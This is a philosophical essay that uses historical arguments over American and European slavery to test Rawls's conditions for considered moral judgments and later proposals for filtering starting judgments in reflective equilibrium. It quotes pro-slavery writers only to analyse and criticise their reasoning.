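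John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator who owned a plantation and dozens of people, told the Senate in 1837 that slavery was "a positive good". He was known for his confidence and self-control, and the English writer Harriet Martineau called him "the cast-iron man". A year later he said that many southerners had once believed slavery to be an evil, but that this folly was gone. Southern opinion had therefore shifted within living memory. A young southerner who grew up after the shift would not have noticed it by checking whether her own view stayed the same.

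James Henry Hammond, another South Carolina senator, owned more than 300 people. In his Senate speech of March 1858 he argued that every society needs a class to do its drudgery, which he compared to the mudsill, the lowest timber of a house. He said the South had found an inferior race suited to this work and "happy, content, unaspiring". He thought northern labourers were slaves in all but name, and warned that they could overturn the government if they ever combined. Hammond was plainly angry at the North, which he accused of making war on southern homes. But his view did not depend on that day's anger, since he had already defended slavery at length in 1845, in two open letters to the English abolitionist Thomas Clarkson.

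Of the later conditions, only the one about personal gain clearly excludes these three men. It excludes all three only on the broad reading, where any stake in the truth of a judgment counts, because Dew gained nothing directly by finishing his essay.

### Defenders who owned no slaves

John Henry Hopkins was the Episcopal bishop of Vermont, whose first constitution had prohibited adult slavery. He wrote *Bible View of Slavery* (1861) in reply to a letter asking for his opinion. He said he would be as ready as anyone to condemn slavery if his own feelings could settle the question, since "all my prejudices of education, habit, and social position stand entirely opposed to it". But he believed that a Christian must submit his "weak and erring intellect" to scripture, which he thought permitted slavery.

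Hopkins's evidence was a series of biblical passages in which Noah cursed Canaan to be a servant, Abraham had 318 servants born in his house, and an angel told Hagar, a slave who had fled harsh treatment, to go back and submit to her mistress. Hopkins granted that slavery might be a "physical evil" and denied only that it was a sin. He added that he would even "rejoice" in a plan for gradual abolition if everyone consented to it peacefully.

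Hopkins had published a lecture on slavery in 1851, and his last major defence of it was the 376-page *A scriptural, ecclesiastical, and historical view of slavery* (1864). He held his view for over a decade, against his own inclinations and while owning no slaves, so it meets the conditions about as well as any judgment could. His critics suspected political motives. According to Drisler's reply to *Bible View of Slavery* (1863), a New York association reissued the essay to influence an election in Pennsylvania. Drisler added in a closing note that a clergyman had reported that much of the original letter argued for the southern states' right to secede. These are reasons to distrust how others used the essay, and perhaps Hopkins's loyalties, but they do not show that he stood to gain personally.

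The condition of confidence works especially badly here. Hopkins felt that slavery should be condemned, but he was convinced that God allowed it and dismissed the feeling as a product of his upbringing. Keeping only the judgments he held with confidence would therefore keep his defence of slavery and discard the feeling, which was right.

Hopkins was unusual for a northern bishop, but most white southerners, like him, owned no slaves. The 1860 census counted about 394,000 slaveholders in the fifteen slave states, which had about 1.5 million free families. If each slaveholder belonged to a different family, about 26% of free families owned at least one slave. The share was close to half in Mississippi and only about 3% in Delaware.

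Whether the other families had a stake depends on how broadly one defines it. James D. B. De Bow, a southern editor who had run the previous census, published a pamphlet in 1860 to persuade them that they did. He argued that slavery gave every white man a status above that of a servant, and that a hard-working one could hope to buy slaves himself. If status and hope count as gain, the condition excludes almost all white southerners. It then also excludes Hinton Rowan Helper, a white North Carolinian who attacked slavery in 1857 because he thought it impoverished men like him.

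People continued to defend slavery after they could no longer profit from owning slaves in the United States. In *White Supremacy and Negro Subordination* (1868), John H. Van Evrie argued that God had designed Black people for a subordinate place and that freedom would kill them. Van Evrie was a New York physician who part-owned a firm that published a pro-slavery magazine, so he may have profited from his readers. He predicted that America would probably have no free Black people left within a hundred years, but the 1970 census counted more than 22 million Black Americans.

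### Opponents who had a stake or were angry

David Walker was born free in North Carolina and ran a clothing shop in Boston. His *Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the World* (1829) is a furious pamphlet, full of exclamation marks, that accuses white Christians of treating Black people worse than any heathen nation had treated its slaves. Walker wrote that he had travelled through much of the country and observed conditions there. He was already free and stood to gain little directly from abolition, but he still fails the condition on self-interest if it is read broadly, since he had every reason to want Black people to have equal standing.

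Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, had as great a stake in the question as anyone. In his 1852 speech on the Fourth of July, he said that the time called for "scorching irony, not convincing argument", but the speech also contains careful arguments. In one, he pointed out that southern states banned teaching slaves to read, while nobody passed such laws about animals, so the legislators must already have known that slaves were human beings with minds. A person can reason well while angry, but a strict condition of calm would have excluded the speech.

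Lenman suggests a milder rule, under which a judgment counts if the person stands by it after calming down. This rule would admit Douglass's judgment, because he never changed his mind, but it would also admit Hammond's for the same reason.

The table applies the later conditions, using the broad reading of personal gain.

| Person | View of slavery | Nothing to gain | Calm | Confident | Constant over time |
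|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dew | defended | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Calhoun | defended | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Hammond | defended | no | not always | yes | yes |
| Hopkins | defended | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| White southerners without slaves | mostly accepted | disputed | varied | mostly | mostly |
| Walker | opposed | no | no | yes | yes, until his death in 1830 |
| Douglass | opposed | no | not always | yes | yes |

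Hopkins is the only named person who meets every condition, though many calm white northerners with no stake in slavery opposed it and would also pass. The list of people is too short and too deliberately chosen to give an error rate, but the census allows an estimate of whom a rule against personal gain would have excluded in the slave states. If the rule excluded every enslaved person and every member of a slaveholding family, it would have removed nearly 4 million enslaved people and about 2.2 million free people, or half the population, assuming slaveholding families were of average size. Almost two thirds of the people excluded would have been enslaved, and most of the people left would have been white southerners who lived among slaveholders and heard mainly their side.

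### The stricter tests of 1951

Rawls's earlier list is stricter, and some of its tests give quite different results. The first requires that the judge be safe from the foreseeable consequences of the judgment. Douglass fails it, because his 1845 *Narrative* named his owner, who still had a legal right to reclaim him. He soon left for Britain and stayed there until supporters had bought his freedom. Hammond was not safe either, because a senator for South Carolina who condemned slavery would have lost his seat and probably had to leave the state. The test excludes nearly everyone in the South, on both sides of the question. It arguably excludes Hopkins too, since he could foresee an angry response from other clergy, and Episcopal churchmen in Pennsylvania did sign a public protest against his letter.

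Rawls required that a judgment be intuitive, meaning that the judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. This test excludes Hopkins's defence of slavery. He began with the principle that whatever scripture permits is no sin, collected the relevant passages, and drew the conclusion against his own inclination. If he had reported his untutored response instead, he would have condemned slavery. However, Rawls did not present the test as a protection against prejudice, and it would not have excluded Hammond, who seems to have felt no conflict.

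The requirement of a fair hearing excludes far more defenders than any later condition. Enslaved people had no fair opportunity to state their side, so no southern defender met this requirement. Southern courts generally did not let them testify against white people, and several states made it a crime to teach them to read. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them.

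A master could not learn how his slaves felt about their treatment just by asking them. In his *Narrative*, Douglass describes a man who met his owner, Colonel Lloyd, on the road and did not recognise him, because Lloyd owned so many people. Lloyd asked whether the colonel treated him well, and the man said no. A few weeks later, Lloyd sold him to a trader bound for Georgia for finding fault with his master. Douglass says this was why slaves, when a stranger asked about their condition, almost always said they were content. A planter who sincerely reported that his slaves were happy may have been repeating what they had told him.

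The hearing requirement also excludes the judgments of many opponents of slavery. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that British abolitionists did not really ask enslaved people what they wanted for themselves. Nearly all of them assumed that freed people would go on working much as before. Their belief that slavery was wrong would therefore not yet count under the test. They could correct this more easily than the planters could, since former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano were publishing in London and could speak there without risking a sale to Georgia.

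Rawls's test requires competent judges to agree on a judgment. Educated Americans were sharply divided over slavery by the 1830s, so neither "slavery is wrong" nor "slavery is permissible" would have passed, and reflective equilibrium would have had to begin without any view on the subject. This would have protected the process from the defenders' confidence, but the method would also have offered no guidance on slavery when people most needed it.

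Before the dispute over slavery, the test would have done harm, because anyone who surveyed respected thinkers would have found near agreement that slavery was acceptable. A review in The New York Review of Books notes that the Roman philosopher Seneca wrote powerfully for treating slaves as fellow humans but never suggested abolishing slavery. The Western world took more than 1,500 years to reach that idea, apart from isolated voices that nobody listened to.

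This result changes if the survey includes enslaved people. Brown said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that enslaved men and women everywhere did whatever they could to get out of slavery. They were surely as intelligent as their masters on average, and they knew more about what slavery was like. If they count as competent judges, competent people probably never agreed that slavery was acceptable, and they seemed to agree only because the survey left out enslaved people.

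### Who counts as competent

Rawls had a reason to count enslaved people among the competent judges, because in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* he rejected ideologies that define competence by race or class. A planter who said that only white people can judge what is just would be defining competence by race.

Defenders of slavery usually put the point differently. In *Sociology for the South* (1854), the Virginia lawyer George Fitzhugh described a Black person as "but a grown up child". He asked whether the average enslaved person equalled a well-informed white child of fourteen in intelligence and prudence, and replied that people who had lived among enslaved people for forty years thought not. Intelligence and knowledge are the first two traits on Rawls's list. Fitzhugh could have said that he was applying them fairly and had merely found that one race fell short.

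His claim was false because he was wrong about the facts, not because of the criterion's form. A criterion that never mentions race can still exclude a whole race if the people who apply it have false beliefs about that race. Slaveholders had ensured that slaves had little schooling, which made these beliefs easier to maintain.

Sympathetic knowledge is harder to use for this purpose, because the judge has to learn what an interest means to the people who have it. Hammond did not try to learn what his slaves wanted. He said they were too weak in intellect to want anything that would trouble him. Fitzhugh probably believed that forty years of living among slaves met the requirement. The preface to John Fletcher's *Studies on Slavery, in Easy Lessons* (1852) similarly calls Fletcher amply qualified to weigh both sides because he was born and educated in the North and had long lived in the South.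 The preface writer took exposure to two kinds of white opinion to cover the whole subject.

### What moral argument achieved

If the conditions fail to keep a prejudice out, the later steps of reflective equilibrium may still remove it. In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Elizabeth Anderson (2015) examined the American debate over slavery and found that the familiar methods of moral philosophy did little to move slavery's defenders.

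White abolitionists relied heavily on the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Southern ministers interpreted the rule more narrowly. The Presbyterian James Henley Thornwell preached in 1850 that it requires only what it would be reasonable to expect in the other person's position. A judge, for example, does not have to free a prisoner just because he would want to go free himself. On this reading, a master must treat his slaves as he could reasonably ask to be treated if he were a slave, but the rule does not address whether anyone should be a slave. Anderson concludes that such principles did not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about how to apply them.

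Imagined role reversal had a similar weakness. It requires people to be impartial between two positions, but it does not correct false beliefs about either, because a person who imagines being someone else has to rely on his own beliefs about what that person is like. The novelist William Gilmore Simms claimed in *Slavery in America* (1838) that slavery had rescued Africans from cannibalism, improved their health and lengthened their lives. Someone who believed this and imagined himself as an African captive would probably have been grateful for the rescue. Fitzhugh's readers could likewise imagine being children in need of a guardian.

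Anderson argues that reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists, because many white people on both sides accepted some of the same authoritarian, biblical and racist premises. Fitzhugh's argument shows how coherent a defence of slavery could be. He began with judgments that nearly everyone shared, such as that it would be criminal to set white children free at fourteen to fend for themselves. He explained them by the principle that government should suit the capacities of the people it governs. He claimed that Black adults had the capacities of children, and concluded that they needed masters. An opponent who agreed about the children and also thought Black people childlike could object to very little in this argument.

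A careful person could still have found conflicts in the defenders' views. Abraham Lincoln worked through some of them in a private note of about 1854. He reasoned that if a man may enslave another because his own skin is lighter, he must accept slavery under the first person he meets with skin lighter than his. If the justification is superior intellect, he must accept slavery under anyone cleverer. Hammond's speech was open to the same objection, since he said that every society needs a menial class but that white people should never be slaves. A defender could avoid the conflict by insisting, as Hammond did, that race mattered in itself. Fitting judgments together can show a person that he needs this premise, but it cannot force him to give it up.

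Defenders of slavery claimed that slaves were better off than free workers in the North. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson also observes that slaves continually escaped north while free workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved, which the defenders should have found hard to explain. Each escape was evidence against the claim that slaves accepted their condition. The defenders had this evidence, but it came from the behaviour of people whose opinions they did not count. Anderson's own remedies rely more on organised resistance by such people than on better private reasoning.

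### Condorcet's timetable

Anderson's most telling example is an opponent of slavery, the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet. In 1781 he published a book in which he called slaveholding a crime and denied that owners deserved any compensation. He owned no plantation and wrote from France. He believed that nature had given Black people the same reason and virtues as white people, and he worked publicly for abolition for years. Few people in the eighteenth century were in a better position to judge slavery.

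Yet Condorcet wanted most slaves to remain slaves for decades. Bergès sets out his scheme in *Slavery, the French Revolution and Condorcet's Childhood Argument*. Children born after the law was passed would become free at 35, and those under 15 at the time would become free at 40. Anyone older would wait until 50 and could then choose between staying with the master and moving to an institution that would feed them. Condorcet assumed a life expectancy of 65, which a person of 15 would reach in fifty years, so he calculated that nobody would be a slave for life after that time. Bergès thinks few of the enslaved would have lived to benefit, because slavery in the French colonies killed people much younger.

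Condorcet gave several reasons for the delay. He thought slavery had damaged its victims so badly that, like children, they could not live independently without harming themselves or others. He feared that freed people would be destitute, since their masters owned their homes and tools. He also feared that masters would beat pregnant women if the law freed children at birth. Bergès points out that he overlooked an obvious solution to the last problem, which was to free the women too.

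Anderson finds the bias by comparing Condorcet's views on slaves with his views on women. He wanted women to have equal political rights at once. He acknowledged that women lacked education, but his 1790 essay on women's citizenship replied that most working men would also lose their rights by this standard. He did not extend this reasoning to slaves. One could defend him by saying that slavery does more damage than poor schooling, and that his fear of violence by the planters was realistic. But he assumed, with no evidence beyond his own speculation, that the damage affected every adult slave.

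None of the later conditions would have caught the mistake. A test for hostility to Black people would also have missed it, because the defender of slavery believed he was their friend. In his preface, he addressed the enslaved and said he knew they would never read his book.

### Whether the American case is typical

Anderson's 2015 paper rests mainly on one change of opinion in one country, and the American South was an extreme case. Slaves were among the largest forms of wealth there, and slaveholders controlled the state governments. Arguments that failed against people with so much to lose might work well elsewhere. Abolitionists and planters also argued in front of millions of northerners, many of whom came to oppose at least the spread of slavery before the Civil War. The planters' response alone is therefore a poor measure of how well moral argument worked.

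Anderson has also discussed a case outside the United States. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes a lecture in which she discusses John Newton, an English slave trader who later became a clergyman and wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade while he worked in it. He came to regard it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He left the sea in 1754 and published his condemnation in 1788, so he had more than thirty years in which he could have reflected calmly on the trade before condemning it in print.

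The political scientist Neta Crawford gives argument more credit. In *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002) she traces five centuries of debate about colonialism, slavery and forced labour, and contends that ethical arguments helped to end practices that were still profitable, partly by making people defend what they had taken for granted. Her study is much broader than Anderson's, but the long period makes it harder to separate the effect of an argument from other causes.

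Brown's work on Britain, often cited as evidence of the power of ideas, only partly supports that view. Antislavery feeling was widespread there by the 1780s, and he thinks Enlightenment and evangelical thought deepened it. Under an old legal argument, slaves were captives from just wars whose captors had spared their lives. By mid-century people had come to see this as a convenient fiction, so criticism did destroy one respectable defence of slavery. But many people who were horrified by the slave trade did nothing about it. Brown believes the American Revolution turned slavery into a political issue, because each side used it to blame the other, and that the change also had to seem useful to powerful people.

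This suggests that Anderson's finding combines two failures. A method of moral reasoning can fail to change what people believe, or it can change their beliefs without changing what they do. Reflective equilibrium is meant to improve only beliefs. In Britain, beliefs seem to have changed well before behaviour did, which is a better result for moral argument than Anderson reports from the American South.

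The Quakers, a Christian group committed to peace and to the idea that God's light is open to everyone, are perhaps the best evidence against her pessimism. Brown says they had owned slaves since they first arrived in the Americas. Dissenters argued that slaveholding was incompatible with the group's own values, and in 1776 the Quakers' Philadelphia meeting decided to expel members who would not free their slaves. The appeal to shared convictions did move slaveholders, much as reflective equilibrium would predict, but the threat of expulsion and the community's unusual openness to dissent also helped.

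Brown's history also poses a problem for the screening conditions. He says that nearly every abolitionist had another purpose that mattered to them at least as much as slavery. Clarkson, whom he considers the movement's most important figure in England, saw it as a way to make his name. He had first studied the slave trade to win a Latin essay prize at Cambridge, and what he read appalled him. A strict rule against personal gain would cast doubt on his judgment, and a strict requirement of calm would cast doubt on the judgments of many people he persuaded. Clarkson reported that a printed diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, with 454 people packed into it, struck everyone who saw it with immediate horror.

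### Whether the defenders chose not to know

A defender of the conditions can reply that these men only appeared to satisfy them. Rawls's later conditions include a desire to reach a correct decision. Someone who avoids finding out the truth does not have that desire, however calm and confident he is.

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams provides the best support for this reply in *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994). Affected ignorance is choosing not to know what one can and should know. A person may avoid asking questions, use euphemisms, or refuse to consider that a familiar practice could be wrong. Moody-Adams argues against philosophers who excuse past slaveholders because, they say, their culture left them unable to see that slavery was wrong. She thinks that cultures rarely make people completely unable to see such wrongs, and that people usually help to keep themselves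 ignorant.

Calhoun fits this description closely. The census of 1840 appeared to show that Black people in the free states went insane far more often than slaves did. Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts doctor, found that it recorded insane Black residents in towns where no Black people lived. In Worcester it had counted the white patients of an asylum as Black. Calhoun, by then Secretary of State, used the figures anyway in an official letter to the British minister in 1844, claiming that one in 96 Black people in the free states was deaf, blind, insane or mentally disabled, compared with one in 672 in the slave states. When the former president John Quincy Adams pressed him about the mistakes, Calhoun answered, according to Adams's diary, that there were so many errors that they balanced one another.

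Ordinary white southerners had less access to statistics, but they had newspapers. In 1839 the abolitionist Theodore Weld published *American Slavery As It Is*, compiled with Angelina and Sarah Grimké largely from southern papers. It reprinted notices in which owners described runaways by their scars, brands and missing fingers. Anyone who read the local paper could have seen that the claim of general kindness was false. Brown similarly says that the campaign in Britain made visible "what everybody knew but didn't want to think about".

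Condorcet also had opportunities to learn better. Bergès shows that he moved in the same circles as the playwright Olympe de Gouges, who had little formal education and did not think that slaves needed schooling before they could live in freedom. In 1791 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Condorcet about Benjamin Banneker, a gifted Black mathematician, though the letter may never have reached him. The fullest answer to Condorcet's timetable came only after his death. In 1824 the English abolitionist Elizabeth Heyrick compared gradual emancipation to keeping a sick man in a plague house until he had learned to enjoy fresh air. But anyone could have seen without reading Heyrick that more years of slavery were a poor remedy for its effects.

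The reply is therefore right about some defenders, but it saves the conditions by making them much more demanding. If the desire to judge correctly includes looking for unwelcome evidence and correcting mistakes that others point out, the conditions again require most of the inquiry that Rawls required in 1951 and later left out. The stricter condition avoids circularity because it does not have to mention slavery. One could ask of any judgment whether the person who made it had read and answered the best case against it. Calhoun would fail this test, while Douglass, who knew the slaveholders' arguments thoroughly, would pass.

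This condition would be harder to apply to oneself, because a person who avoids a subject usually has an explanation, such as that abolitionist pamphlets are full of lies. The phrase "should know" also leaves room for hindsight, since nobody can investigate everything, and it is easy now to see which questions the planters ought to have asked. Hopkins might have met the condition anyway. Christianity Today's *An Uncertain Trumpet* describes southern clergy who thought slavery more Christian than free labour but urged its radical reform, so they had evidently noticed its cruelty. Hopkins had noticed it too. He quoted a verse from Exodus under which a master who beats a slave goes unpunished if the slave survives for a day or two, "for he is his money". He concluded that masters were allowed to beat their slaves within certain limits, and that unless the slave died at once, the master's loss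 of property was penalty enough.

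## A stricter filter, or no filter at all

Bishop Hopkins met all of Rawls's later conditions and still defended slavery. Some critics of reflective equilibrium think such cases require a stricter filter that admits only judgments a person has good reason to believe. Some of the method's defenders would instead admit every judgment a person holds.

### Believed and credible

The philosopher Richard Brandt argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that fitting judgments together cannot justify them unless at least some of them have initial credibility, meaning support from something other than their fit with the person's other judgments. Firm belief is not enough. Suppose a man believes that left-handed people are dishonest, that shopkeepers should watch them and that juries should distrust them. These beliefs fit together well, but if he has no reason for any of them, their fit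 gives him no reason to keep them. Brandt later complained that the method seems to be only "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

Agreement among independent sources makes their answer more credible only if each source already has some credibility of its own. Suppose three such sources give the same answer to a yes-or-no question on which the evidence is otherwise evenly balanced. If each source is right 60% of the time, the chance that their shared answer is correct is about 77%. If each is right only half the time, the chance stays at 50%, however many of them agree.

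Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, concedes that the starting judgments need some credibility of their own. So do Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, who point out that Nelson Goodman and Israel Scheffler had said much the same in the 1950s. But Beisbart and Brun do not think this requires a stricter filter because, in their view, only some of the judgments that remain at the end need independent credibility, and a person can discover during the process which ones lack it. They also think that a normal person's sense of what is credible is reasonably accurate, and that anyone who is not a sceptic must assume something like this.

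That assumption seems safe for judgments about whether it is raining, but much less safe for judgments affected by a shared bias, since Koriat's students felt surer of popular answers even when those answers were wrong. Brandt's distinction matters most in such a case, because what a person finds credible differs from what is credible.

### The argument from random killing

Kelly and McGrath, who also objected that Rawls's conditions silence victims of discrimination, developed Brandt's worry into a general argument. They imagine someone who judges that "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly". He could judge this calmly, with complete confidence and without expecting to gain from it. His judgment would then count as considered, although nothing supports it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt wonder whether he would also accept that somebody might kill him at random, but they allow the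 example for the sake of argument.

Rawls's conditions describe the circumstances in which people usually judge well, but people sometimes judge badly in good circumstances, as when a well-rested chess player gives away her queen. They also sometimes judge well in bad circumstances. A man who is drunk and furious may still see that it would be wrong to set fire to his neighbour's house with the children inside. So whether a judgment meets the conditions does not settle whether it is a good starting point.

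Kelly and McGrath see no guarantee that the later steps of reflective equilibrium will remove bad judgments. They think the man could keep his judgment about killing by changing everything that conflicts with it. By contrast, they say, someone who begins to study fruit flies with baseless assumptions will have to correct or abandon them if she applies the best scientific methods correctly.

Kelly and McGrath therefore propose to begin only from judgments that the person is justified in holding. This strong filter excludes the judgment about random killing and admits the judgment of a person of colour that she deserves equal consideration, whatever her stake in it. But if some judgments are justified before the process begins, something other than reflective equilibrium must have justified them. Kelly and McGrath then find it more interesting to ask what makes some starting judgments more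 reasonable than others and how people can recognise the more reasonable ones.

A person can usually tell whether she is calm, and with some effort she can find out whether she stands to gain. It is harder for her to tell whether she is justified. Hopkins would have said that he was and cited his biblical passages as proof, so his defence of slavery would have passed the strong filter if he had applied it himself. An outsider could have applied it better, but only after working out whether the passages were good evidence about right and wrong, which was a large part of the dispute.

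Kelly and McGrath could answer that they are explaining what makes the results of moral reasoning justified, not offering a test that people can apply to themselves. A conclusion drawn from unjustified premises is unjustified even if the person never finds out. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to call Hopkins's final view justified merely because it was coherent. But it does not help someone in his position discover the mistake.

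### Letting every judgment in

Rechnitzer and Schmidt propose the opposite, that a person should admit every judgment to which she has at least a minimal commitment, even if she accepts it only as a working hypothesis. She may still leave out made-up judgments that nobody holds. She takes self-interest, strong emotion and doubt into account later, when she has to decide which of two conflicting judgments to change.

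Much of their case rests on the objections to individual conditions, which may exclude what a victim, an angry person or a hesitant person has noticed. They add that working towards an equilibrium is partly creative, and that people think better when they have more judgments to work with. Even a wrong judgment may lead someone to ask a useful question.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt do not rule out filters altogether. A person may use one if she has first justified it by the method, without any filter. For example, she might ask whether people who profit from a decision tend to judge it badly, examine the evidence, and conclude that she should set aside such judgments in her inquiry into taxes. Her rule would then have the same standing as her other conclusions, and she could revise it if it led to implausible results. They suggest that people could justify a special role for perception in the natural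 sciences in a similar way.

This avoids a circularity, because the person does not need a filter to choose a filter, but she can still choose a bad one. If she uses her existing judgments to assess possible filters, a prejudice among those judgments can influence her choice. Fitzhugh believed that Black adults had the minds of children, and he could have used that belief to justify a rule against counting their opinions. The rule would have fitted the rest of his views very well, and it would have excluded the testimony most likely to correct them.

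In reply to the random-killing example, Rechnitzer and Schmidt deny that the method fails merely because such a judgment could conceivably survive. Some principles of logic and physics seemed absurd before people understood the reasons for them. If a full inquiry supported random killing, we would be able to explain why it had seemed wrong to us. If it turned out to be reasonable for only one person, the rest of us could still reach a different equilibrium and act on it.

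Their other reply is more convincing. They say that the judgment in favour of random killing would almost certainly not survive a wide process, which requires more than consistent beliefs. The person also needs principles that explain judgments across many cases, and he has to respond to the reasons against his view. Many arguments count against random killing, including those from human rights and the Golden Rule, and most people firmly accept their premises. It is hard to think of even one argument for it with at all credible premises. The other judgments would therefore outweigh this one, however strongly he held it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt also point out that Kelly and McGrath never describe a process that leaves the judgment intact, and never say which assumptions about fruit flies science would correct or how.

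As Rechnitzer and Schmidt admit, this reply relies on an empirical assumption about people's actual moral commitments. The assumption is plainly true for random killing, where the judgment is easy to reject because nothing else in anyone's morality supports it. But prejudices that have lasted for generations usually have a lot of support. A planter in 1850 could defend slavery by citing scripture, law, his neighbours' opinions and what he took to be the facts about race. He also accepted the Golden Rule, but ministers such as Thornwell had taught him to interpret it in a way that allowed slavery.

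### A coherent prejudice in the formal model

A computer model makes it possible to follow such a prejudice through the process step by step. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a list of sentences and their negations, together with the arguments that connect them. A person begins with some of these sentences as her judgments. She chooses the theory that scores best given those judgments, then the judgments that score best given that theory, and so on until nothing changes. The score is:

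total = (*a* × account) + (*s* × systematicity) + (*f* × faithfulness)

The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1, and each of the three measures has a maximum of 1.

- Account measures how well the theory matches the person's current judgments. It falls when the theory contradicts a judgment or fails to imply it, and falls by less when the theory implies something that the person has not yet accepted.
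- Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many consequences. It equals 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences that follow)², counting the principles themselves among those sentences, so a theory with a single principle always scores 1.
- Faithfulness measures how many of the starting judgments the person has kept. It equals 1 − (number dropped or denied ÷ number of sentences in the topic)². New judgments cost nothing.

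In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues use seven sentences and set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The sentences have no content, but the first could be the principle that masters may own Black people and nobody else, and the second the principle that nobody may own another person. The slavery principle implies three verdicts: that the law may treat Black and white people differently, that a runaway must return to his master, and that nobody may own a white man. The liberty principle also implies the verdict about white men, but it contradicts the one about runaways and leaves open whether the law may treat people differently in other ways. The principles also disagree about a sixth sentence, that a field hand is entitled to keep what he earns, and the seventh does not matter here.

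In one of the examples, the person starts with only the three verdicts. Under the model, she adopts the slavery principle, because that single principle explains all three. She keeps the verdicts and adds two conclusions, that the liberty principle is false and that the field hand is not entitled to his earnings. She ends up with more prejudiced judgments than she started with. Her position has a perfect score on all three measures, so changing the weights would not help. If all three measures have some weight, no other position can score as well.

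In another example, the person also starts with the judgment that nobody may own another person, which contradicts her verdict about runaways. The model drops the liberty principle, although it is as simple as the slavery principle and would have fitted a revised set of judgments equally well. The only difference is in faithfulness. Keeping the slavery principle means losing one of the four starting judgments (faithfulness 48/49), while keeping the liberty principle means losing two (45/49), so the best judgment in the set is rejected because it is outnumbered.

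The two proposals can be compared using this model. It counts all starting judgments equally, but Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for individual judgments would be easy to add. Suppose the person is a slaveholder who has a stake in the verdicts on runaways and unequal laws, and who feels hesitant about the liberty principle. (He also has a stake in the verdict about white men, but both principles preserve it.) He can exclude the suspect judgments or give them less weight. The discounts in the table are invented for illustration.

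| Treatment of the starting judgments | Weight lost by keeping the slavery principle | Weight lost by keeping the liberty principle | Principle that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all equally | 1 | 2 | slavery |
| Exclude the two self-interested verdicts | 1 | 0 | liberty |
| Count each of those two as 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | liberty |
| Exclude the hesitant judgment | 0 | 2 | slavery |
| Count the two verdicts as 0.4 each and the hesitant judgment as 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | slavery |

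A filter on self-interest corrects the slaveholder's prejudice here, but a filter on confidence makes it impossible to challenge. Rechnitzer and Schmidt's proposal can also correct it, but only if he discounts his self-interested verdicts heavily enough. In the last row, he follows their recommendation to allow for both interest and doubt, yet he still ends up defending slavery. They give no rule for the size of each discount, and a slaveholder would probably underestimate his own bias.

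Their proposal still has one advantage over the confidence filter. In the last row the liberty principle loses by 0.3, and it would win if he found one more good argument for it or one more judgment that it explained. If he had excluded the principle at the start, he would have had nothing to add the new support to.

### Whether the process is too conservative

The example has only seven sentences, arranged to be easy to follow. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel ran the same model on 11,250 randomly generated set-ups to test whether it mostly preserves what people already think. He compared it with two deliberately crude procedures. The first, streamlining, looks for the smallest set of principles behind the starting judgments and then adjusts the judgments to match. The second keeps all the starting judgments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random.

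Freivogel measured how far people moved from their starting judgments, whether contradictions remained, and how few principles they needed at the end. With one set of weights, the model did worse than the crude procedures on the first two measures and about as well on the third, but with another set it did better on all three. The sets that worked well generally gave a lot of weight to account and systematicity. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium need not be too conservative.

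The simulations answer the charge that the method can only tidy up what a person already believes. They are weaker evidence that the method corrects prejudice, because their sentences have no meaning and none is right or wrong. A person who moves a long way from her starting judgments may have moved in the wrong direction. The slaveholder in the example with four starting judgments made a real revision when he gave up the liberty principle. Systematicity did not help him, because "nobody may own another person" and "masters may own Black people and nobody else" are equally simple principles.

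One might still hope to protect people from their prejudices by giving faithfulness very little weight. In *Virtuously Circular*, Freivogel (2023) found another reason to do so. He ran 276,000 set-ups with many different weights and looked at those that ended in the highest-scoring position. When account had more weight than faithfulness, an average of 74% of these reached a complete match, in which the theory implied all of the person's judgments and nothing else. Otherwise, the average was 13%. A person who insists on her starting judgments will therefore often keep some that her theory cannot explain.

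But some faithfulness is still needed because without it, as Beisbart and Brun point out, a person could pick any theory she liked and change all her judgments to suit it. They would limit revision only enough to prevent a change of subject. For example, a theory of promises could not claim that promises have no moral force. This loose limit allows a slaveholder to reverse all his views about slavery, but it gives him no reason to do so.

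The model also cannot test Brandt's objection directly. Freivogel left out independent credibility because including it would have meant choosing a number for each judgment and deciding whether that number could change during the process. The model therefore treats a sound judgment and a baseless one the same at the start. In later simulations, summarised by Brun, Betz and Beisbart in *Reflective equilibrium: conception, formalization, application* (2025), Freivogel found that people with different starting views seldom reached the same final view, although their positions moved closer together and contradicted one another less often.

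### Correction from outside

All these simulations concern the narrow form of the method, or something close to it. Defenders of the wide form expect most of the correction to come from background theories. Beisbart and Brun give the example of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of red at roulette makes black more likely. A person's judgments about particular bets may all be consistent with this belief, so fitting them together will not expose the mistake. But if she is justified in accepting probability theory, she has to give up the belief.

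Beisbart and Brun would have a person deal with bias during the process of reflective equilibrium. She can learn from psychology and other research when memory, intuition or testimony is trustworthy, and reject particular judgments accordingly. She might even become so convinced that her moral views are the product of prejudice and upbringing that she discounts all her verdicts on particular cases. They prefer this to a fixed filter partly because a filter can favor one side in a moral dispute. Excluding judgments made while upset, for instance, assumes that being upset is no guide to injustice.

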